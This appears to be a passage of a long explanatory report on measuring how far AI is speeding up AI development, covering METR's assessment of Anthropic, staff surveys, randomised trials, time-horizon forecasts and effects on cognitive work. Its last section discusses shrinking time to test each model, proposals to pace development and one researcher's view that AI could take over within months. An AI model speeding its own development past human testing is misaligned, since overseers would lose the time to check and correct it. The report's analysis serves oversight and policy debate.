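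AI-led gains could also come in bursts. If code already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, no optimisation can more than double its speed. Agents might quickly exhaust improvements of this kind, which are easy to test, while network design and training data keep improving at the old pace.

### An experiment on labour and compute

Ho and Whitfill think that more statistics on past progress will add little, and call for experiments that randomly assign compute to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour at random as well, using AI agents because hiring enough people would be expensive. Teams would start from the same model and try to cut the compute needed to reach a given score. With equal weights and no duplicated work, the earlier formula predicts these results:

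| Labour | Compute for experiments | Progress if σ = 0.5 | Progress if σ = 1 | Progress if σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last group is necessary because duplicated work can look like a shortage of compute. Suppose ten times the labour yields only 2.2 times the progress. This could be because compute is hard to replace, with an elasticity of substitution a little over 0.6. It could also be because the agents are repeating each other's work and the elasticity is 1. A team with ten times as much labour and compute would make ten times the progress in the first case, but only about five times in the second.

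The experiment would have to run for several rounds, since a single round can't show how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Researchers would also need to retrain models of several sizes with the winning methods, to see whether what agents find through small experiments works just as well in the largest models. If it does, Erdil's argument is much weaker, but if it doesn't, extra agents can't make up for missing compute. Only a few companies could afford the largest tests.

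As a much easier substitute, Cunningham and colleagues also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but they would come from people who make this trade-off in their work.

Companies could also publish more of what they already know. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track how they divide their compute among uses and how much of their research budget goes on capital instead of staff. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but without the actual figure, outsiders can't tell whether agents now take a significant amount of compute away from experiments.

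## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

AI companies have published much more about how much their researchers use AI than about how much faster their models improve as a result. The most striking figures come from staff polls and counts of code, which are weak evidence. The best estimate comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, but most of the evidence isn't public.

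### Polls and code counts

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October the average answer had reached about 12 times, double the figure from a few months earlier. The October figure comes from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji reactions.

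People rarely do the same task both with and without AI, so they have to guess how long it would otherwise have taken. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and thought it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because of how Anthropic had framed the questions.

Even an accurate answer would describe only one person's work. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that quicker preparation doesn't shorten the training run an experiment may depend on, and that many of the extra experiments may produce nothing useful.

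OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Being barely willing to give up 40% of headcount implies a belief that six people with agents are worth about ten without them, or that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below 4 or 12. The estimate still rests on opinion, and people may have reasons besides output for wanting to keep their colleagues.

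Counts of AI-written code, at least, don't depend on people's memory. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share was above 90% in September, according to the company's October securities filing. But the share is weak evidence of speed, because an engineer who dictates every line to Claude has a share of 100% and may be no faster than before.

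The amount of code is not a much better measure. Code per engineer rose eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, and by the third quarter the rise since 2024 was more than 45-fold, according to the filing. The two figures may count code slightly differently, but nothing else Anthropic has published suggests that its research became five times as fast between the two quarters.

Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have paid for earlier. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to this for four years, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of ordinary work.

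Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much the eightfold rise in code had increased research output. Kwa argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's total output more than doubles under all the standard economic models. For example, if output is the square root of code times everything else a researcher does, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If half of the new code is padding, useful code has risen only fourfold and output doubles. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

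### Why the randomised trial stopped working

A randomised trial avoids guesswork by randomly assigning whether a person may use AI on each task. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers, using data from February to June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed it had made them faster. Their mistake is a strong reason to distrust polls, but the tools in the trial are now well over a year old.

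METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR (2026) explained in a February update that these figures are unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

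A trial can understate much of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the other five, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the developer keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven take 70 hours by hand and 54 with AI, a saving of only 23%.

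METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "very weak evidence" of how much. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which each person uses AI for every task or for none. The second design would prevent people from choosing their tasks, but the people keenest on AI would be even less likely to sign up.

### How much of the work AI leads

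Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how much of its research and development AI performs, whatever the effect on speed. The company's prototype "R&D Automation Index" uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI:

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI |
| AL1 and AL2 | People, with smaller amounts of help from AI |
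| AL3 | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys the solution alone |

Anthropic took its examples of work from Slack messages and other internal records, and Claude models did much of the rating. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

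The rise is too large to dismiss, but the exact percentages are uncertain. A Claude model may overstate Claude's contribution, and the records could mislead any rater. For example, someone may report that Claude fixed a bug without mentioning the hour a person spent explaining the bug.

The index also doesn't measure how much faster the work went. Suppose its percentages were shares of the time that the work used to take. If the 26% that AI now leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If the 64% at AL3 also took half as long as before, the speed-up would be 1/(0.10 + 0.32) = 2.4. The work that people and AI do together could therefore contribute more to the speed-up than the work that AI leads.

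### Success rates at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents finish real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

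How much time an AI agent saves depends on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work takes half an hour. If the person does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the average time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, so the person works 1.4 times as fast. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, which is slower than working without the agent. This is one way AI can slow down people who feel it is helping.

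Google has disclosed less. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. The chart indicates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks inside the company that take a person about nine minutes. Naam puts the equivalent for OpenAI at about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give figures 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real AI research, because benchmark tasks have to be clear enough for a program to mark.

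Agents finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks, but the nine- and sixteen-minute figures are much shorter because they require a higher success rate. Agents can often do a long task but still fail at some short ones, so people can't yet stop checking their work. These figures measure reliability at one moment, and agents with low reliability could still be improving rapidly. However, Naam also argues that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted.

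OpenAI's other figures mostly measure activity. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. At the 90th percentile, it rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that researchers had both more compute and better agents by then, so either could explain the record.

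### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Public data on how quickly models improve only partly show whether AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI fitted different curves to four measures of AI capability and checked which best predicted data held out from the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new training method can speed up progress even if people invent it without AI's help.

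Anthropic's Mythos Preview did unusually well on benchmarks in the spring of 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed several possible explanations that did not involve AI doing research. The result could have been a fluke. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's capabilities index and might have caught up. Or Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it could not keep increasing at that rate. Outsiders could not tell these explanations apart.

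METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to try to estimate how much AI had sped up the company's AI development. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training efficiency, compute, headcount, code and agent use. They also interviewed about 15 people, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

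METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October 2026, and METR dated each from the day most employees could use it. The public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The newer models make it more likely that the change is lasting rather than a fluke. Anthropic's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

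The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the real uncertainty is larger. Other choices in the analysis change the result:

| Analysis | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range across alternative assumptions | 1.1–2.9 times |

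According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's early scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

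Unusually slow progress before October 2025 would also make the later acceleration look larger. For example, if Anthropic's score rose by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year afterwards, the rate rose 1.9-fold. But if 14 points a year would have been normal, the later rate is only 1.4 times the normal one. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high, so catching up may explain part of the change.

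METR judged overall, partly from evidence it couldn't publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which removes one of the explanations Todd lists. Other causes are harder to exclude. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

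If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI therefore makes it about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives about 1.2 times if the pace has risen 1.3-fold, and about 2.1 times if it has tripled. All three figures are far below the twelvefold gain that staff reported for their own work.

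The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. Some of the money goes on running AI agents, so part of the acceleration attributed to spending may be due to AI.

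People still direct most of the work at Anthropic. METR heard that AI mainly helps researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" there. For now, this fits assisted acceleration better than compounding acceleration.

METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. If the conclusion is right, the compute limit that Erdil and others predict has not yet taken effect at Anthropic. It could later, since their arguments mostly concern a much larger increase in AI labour.

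The result surprised some close observers. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR writes that a marked acceleration would normally be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence on growing compute.

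### What the public can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

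Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

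METR discloses that it has some reasons to be tactful. Criticising redactions could lose it access to companies in future. One team member also received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR was still willing to contradict Anthropic. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In a private version that METR also read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

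METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for acceleration. The public report gave readers little reason to suspect this.

Another weakness is that the benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on more and more of them. Faster progress on these tasks may not mean equally fast progress on open-ended work. METR notes that the index could also understate progress, since it has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effect. All of this concerns one company, whose rate of progress may not be typical.

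### Measurements that would settle it

In October 2026, Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published figures by then, but each chose its own measure. Anthropic's 26% share of AI-led work is not comparable with OpenAI's 3.1 workdays of agent effort per human workday.

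The simplest addition would be for every leading company to publish its internal models' scores on the same difficult tests, with the date staff could first use each model. That would show whether Anthropic is unusual. The tests would need to include open-ended research that experts judge, because the gap between models' performance on that and on checkable work is one of the main points in dispute.

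Companies could also measure software progress more directly by using their latest methods to train a model of the same size, with the same compute, every few months. Improvements in its score would not depend on how fast they were buying chips. Anthropic gave METR historical figures on algorithmic efficiency, then redacted them. McCandlish's argument is weaker against publishing only the ratio of this year's rate of progress to last year's, because that would reveal much less to competitors than the methods would.

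Outsiders would also need yearly figures for staff and for the compute used in experiments to find AI's share of the speed-up. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers divide their time. If AI were replacing human coding work, for instance, researchers should be spending more of their time choosing experiments and judging results.

Even complete accounts would leave some doubt about cause and effect, which a randomized trial could reduce. A company could choose some teams at random to work without agents, or with last year's agents, for several weeks. It could require them to take part, which METR could not do with its volunteers. Going by OpenAI's survey, a team without agents would feel as if it had lost 40% of its people. Giving teams last year's agents would disrupt their work less and would still show how much the newest ones add.

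Companies would have to repeat these measurements with each new generation of models to distinguish compounding from assisted acceleration. If the AI-led share of work at Anthropic rose from 26% to 60% while the pace stayed at twice the old rate, the limit would probably be the remaining human work or compute. If the pace instead rose to three and then five times the old rate without a matching rise in chips or staff, that would be strong evidence that AI's improvements are feeding further improvement.

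## What faster AI development would change in cognitive work

A better model changes office, technical or scientific work only after several further steps. The model has to finish longer tasks alone, and its work has to cost less than a person's, including the cost of checking it. Companies then have to adopt it and rearrange jobs around it. Any of these steps can take longer than building the model did, so an AI company might release several new models before a customer has finished adopting the first.

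### How long a task AI can finish alone

The best-known measure of the first step is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

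P = σ(k × log₂(h/t)).

P is the chance of success on a task that takes people t hours, h is the time horizon, σ is the S-shaped function that reward models use, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so P is 50%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR had to add harder tasks to measure this, because the old ones gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

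A company with such a model can't hand over every job of 27 hours or less. If k is 0.6, the model would succeed 80% of the time on 5.4-hour tasks, and 98% of the time only on tasks of about 18 minutes. METR (2026) pointed out in January that some work is not worth automating below 98% reliability, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot.

Even 18 minutes may be too generous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. If so, shortening a task from 30 minutes to 18 would hardly make the model more reliable.

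Whether an AI succeeds at a task is less random than its average success rate suggests. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. It always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With experience, a company can learn which tasks to delegate.

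The people METR pays are also new to each task. Naam notes that an expert in the task's field might work up to ten times as fast. A 27-hour task could take that expert less than three hours.

The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also describes METR's trials of models on tasks that require judgement. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

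### Extrapolating the time horizon

Small differences in the doubling time add up quickly. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon after m months is 27 × 2^(m/3.6) hours if it doubles every 3.6 months, and 27 × 2^(m/6) if it doubles every six:

| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| November 2027 | 272 hours (7 working weeks) | 108 hours (under 3 weeks) |
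| November 2028 | 2,740 hours (1.4 working years) | 432 hours (11 weeks) |

The horizon would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in autumn 2028 at the faster rate and around the end of 2029 at the slower one. The slower rate is quite possible, since in January METR (2026) put the average doubling time over the whole record at 196.5 days, or about six and a half months, though it put the average since 2023 at 130.8 days.

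Errors in the starting point affect the forecast less than the choice between the two doubling times, which shifts it by 15 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the forecast by about four months at the faster rate.

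It is even less certain that work inside companies follows the benchmark at all. Naam finds a 33-fold gap between the two horizons at OpenAI, or about five doublings. That equals 18 months of growth at the faster rate if both horizons grow equally fast, but Naam doubts that they do.

### Why machine-learning engineering comes early

Machine-learning engineering happens almost entirely on computers, so an agent can carry out every step itself. A program can often score the result within minutes, as in autoresearch's five-minute experiments. Quick scoring is especially useful for reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each of a very large number of attempts. Agents can also learn from a huge supply of public code and papers.

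Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that AI may not have sped up as much at work that is harder to check. Most other cognitive work lacks at least one of the advantages of machine-learning engineering:

| Task | Entirely on a computer | When the result becomes clear | Examples to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
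| Speeding up training code | Yes | Within minutes | Plentiful |
| Drafting a contract | Mostly | Perhaps years later, in a dispute | Many, but often private |
| Choosing a research direction | Yes | After months or years | Few |
| Finding out whether a drug works | No | After years | Few and expensive |

A task can be easy to check but hard to do. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports estimated success rates at OpenAI of 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A program can test infrastructure more easily than it can judge whether an update is well written, but an agent can fail in many more ways when it works in a large codebase.

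### What a finished task costs

Suppose a task takes a person four hours at $75 an hour, or $300. An agent does it for $20, and the person spends an hour checking the result, so the total is $95. If a more efficient model cuts the agent's cost to $2, the total falls only to $77. After that, nearly all further savings have to come from less checking.

On hard problems, the agent's own costs can also grow faster than its results, as they did in METR's NanoGPT test. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives horizons of zero to $3,300 for six models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%.

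This was a hard test because people had already heavily optimised the training. The result still suggests that companies will find agents cheaper for many small jobs well before they find them cheaper for one large job.

### Scientists with more ideas than experiments

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they mostly put the time back into research. These figures are guesses, like the answers in AI companies' staff polls, but saving that much of a 40-hour week would let the scientists do up to 40/33, or about 1.2 times, as much of the same work.

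About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with 25% who said it had shrunk. If AI raises the number of hypotheses a laboratory's researchers propose each month from 10 to 15, but the laboratory can still test only 10, it will have 60 more untested hypotheses after a year. It will have no more results than before unless AI also helps it choose better hypotheses to test.

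In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a Scientific American article on the survey, Hall notes that AI helps less in the laboratory. AI companies can get through their queue of experiments faster by buying chips, but a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover.

Checking AI's answers also takes time. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to check or revise the answer. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more expertise, so AI seems to save experts the least effort on the hardest parts of their work.

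Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But they had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more optimistic than most scientists.

### Few layoffs, but less hiring

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. HeadTopics' Japanese summary of the report gives these counts:

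| What happened | Companies |
|---|---|
| Employees lost jobs to automation | 2 |
| The company dismissed employees who refused to use AI | 5 |
| The company hired less because of AI | About two-thirds |
| The company hired more because of AI | 10 |
| The company cut outsourcing because of AI | 9 |

Layoffs are therefore a poor early measure of AI's effect on employment. A company that decides not to advertise a job leaves job seekers with one fewer opening without laying anyone off. Cuts in outsourcing affect workers at other companies. Since Anthropic interviewed only its own customers, the counts can't show how common these changes are in the wider economy.

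Anthropic has reorganised its work around AI to an unusual degree. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, employees' AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Junior roles also made up a smaller share of the technical positions the company filled. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports a fall from 27% to 9%. The number of junior hires need not have fallen, because a company that tripled its technical hiring would still take on as many as before.

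Output per person rose, with employees producing more code, closing more sales and processing more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same people over time and found that their output increased as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring better people can't fully explain the increase. But people may adopt a tool when they have more work to do, which would make the tool look more useful than it is.

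Anthropic's employees can't keep up with their agents. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Business Today reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person's input. If the six agent hours per employee hour include this waiting, agents actively work for about 1.2 of them. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI grew from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

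The waiting also blurs the distinction Anthropic's Economic Index tracks between delegating tasks to Claude and collaborating with it, because someone may delegate a task and then answer questions about it all afternoon.

Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge and the ability to implement a plan. But people often develop judgement by doing routine work. At one law firm described in Anthropic's interviews, junior lawyers got less practice once AI wrote the first drafts of some documents. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers correct the drafts together, which restores some of the training but takes senior lawyers' time.

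### Whether agents can go around slow organisations

Kapoor and colleagues expect organisations to set the pace of AI's effects, and Anthropic's interviews partly support them. The most valuable uses of AI often required companies to reorganise roles, which takes longer than buying a subscription. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) similarly argues that another record in METR's results won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control to AI.

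Agents can, however, let people avoid the slow parts of an organisation. An employee who would wait months for the IT department to build a tool can ask an agent to build it that afternoon. At the 58 companies, non-technical staff used AI to write software, mostly for internal work. Of 100 internal programs, 80 automated manual work and 20 replaced software the company already used. A supplier loses business when a customer replaces its product this way, no matter how slowly the supplier's own organisation changes.

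AI agents work best when nobody else has to approve the result. An agent can write a scheduling program in an afternoon, but it can't shorten a drug trial or take legal responsibility for a company's accounts. Even at Anthropic, which wants to automate as much as it can, agents spend most of their time waiting for people. In medicine, law and other regulated work, the pace of change will probably depend on how quickly organisations move. Software companies are more exposed, because their customers can switch to a faster competitor or write their own software.

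### Less time to test each model

The easiest way to keep agents from waiting is to check less of their work. AI companies face the same temptation to check less when they test new models. If Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, testers have roughly half as long to study the same amount of improvement. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks. With task horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the best models at the end of such a review could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as those at the start.

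AI companies can assign more people to safety work. OpenAI says its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, through hiring and transfers from other teams. Outside testers are in a weaker position. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that their access, unlike bank examiners', depends on company policy. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access.

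Others want to slow development itself. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mother Jones describes fears of a catastrophe that soon as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

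Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he instead proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is about as long as METR spent at Anthropic, and shorter than the current doubling time for time horizons, which is roughly 110 days.

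To agree on a limit, companies also need something to measure. They could limit compute, but that would miss gains from more efficient methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi supports this as one measure but points out that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models, so a limit on perplexity would not have slowed it.

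Companies could use bits per byte, as autoresearch does, to compare models that split text into different tokens. They would still have to agree on a test text that none of their models had trained on.
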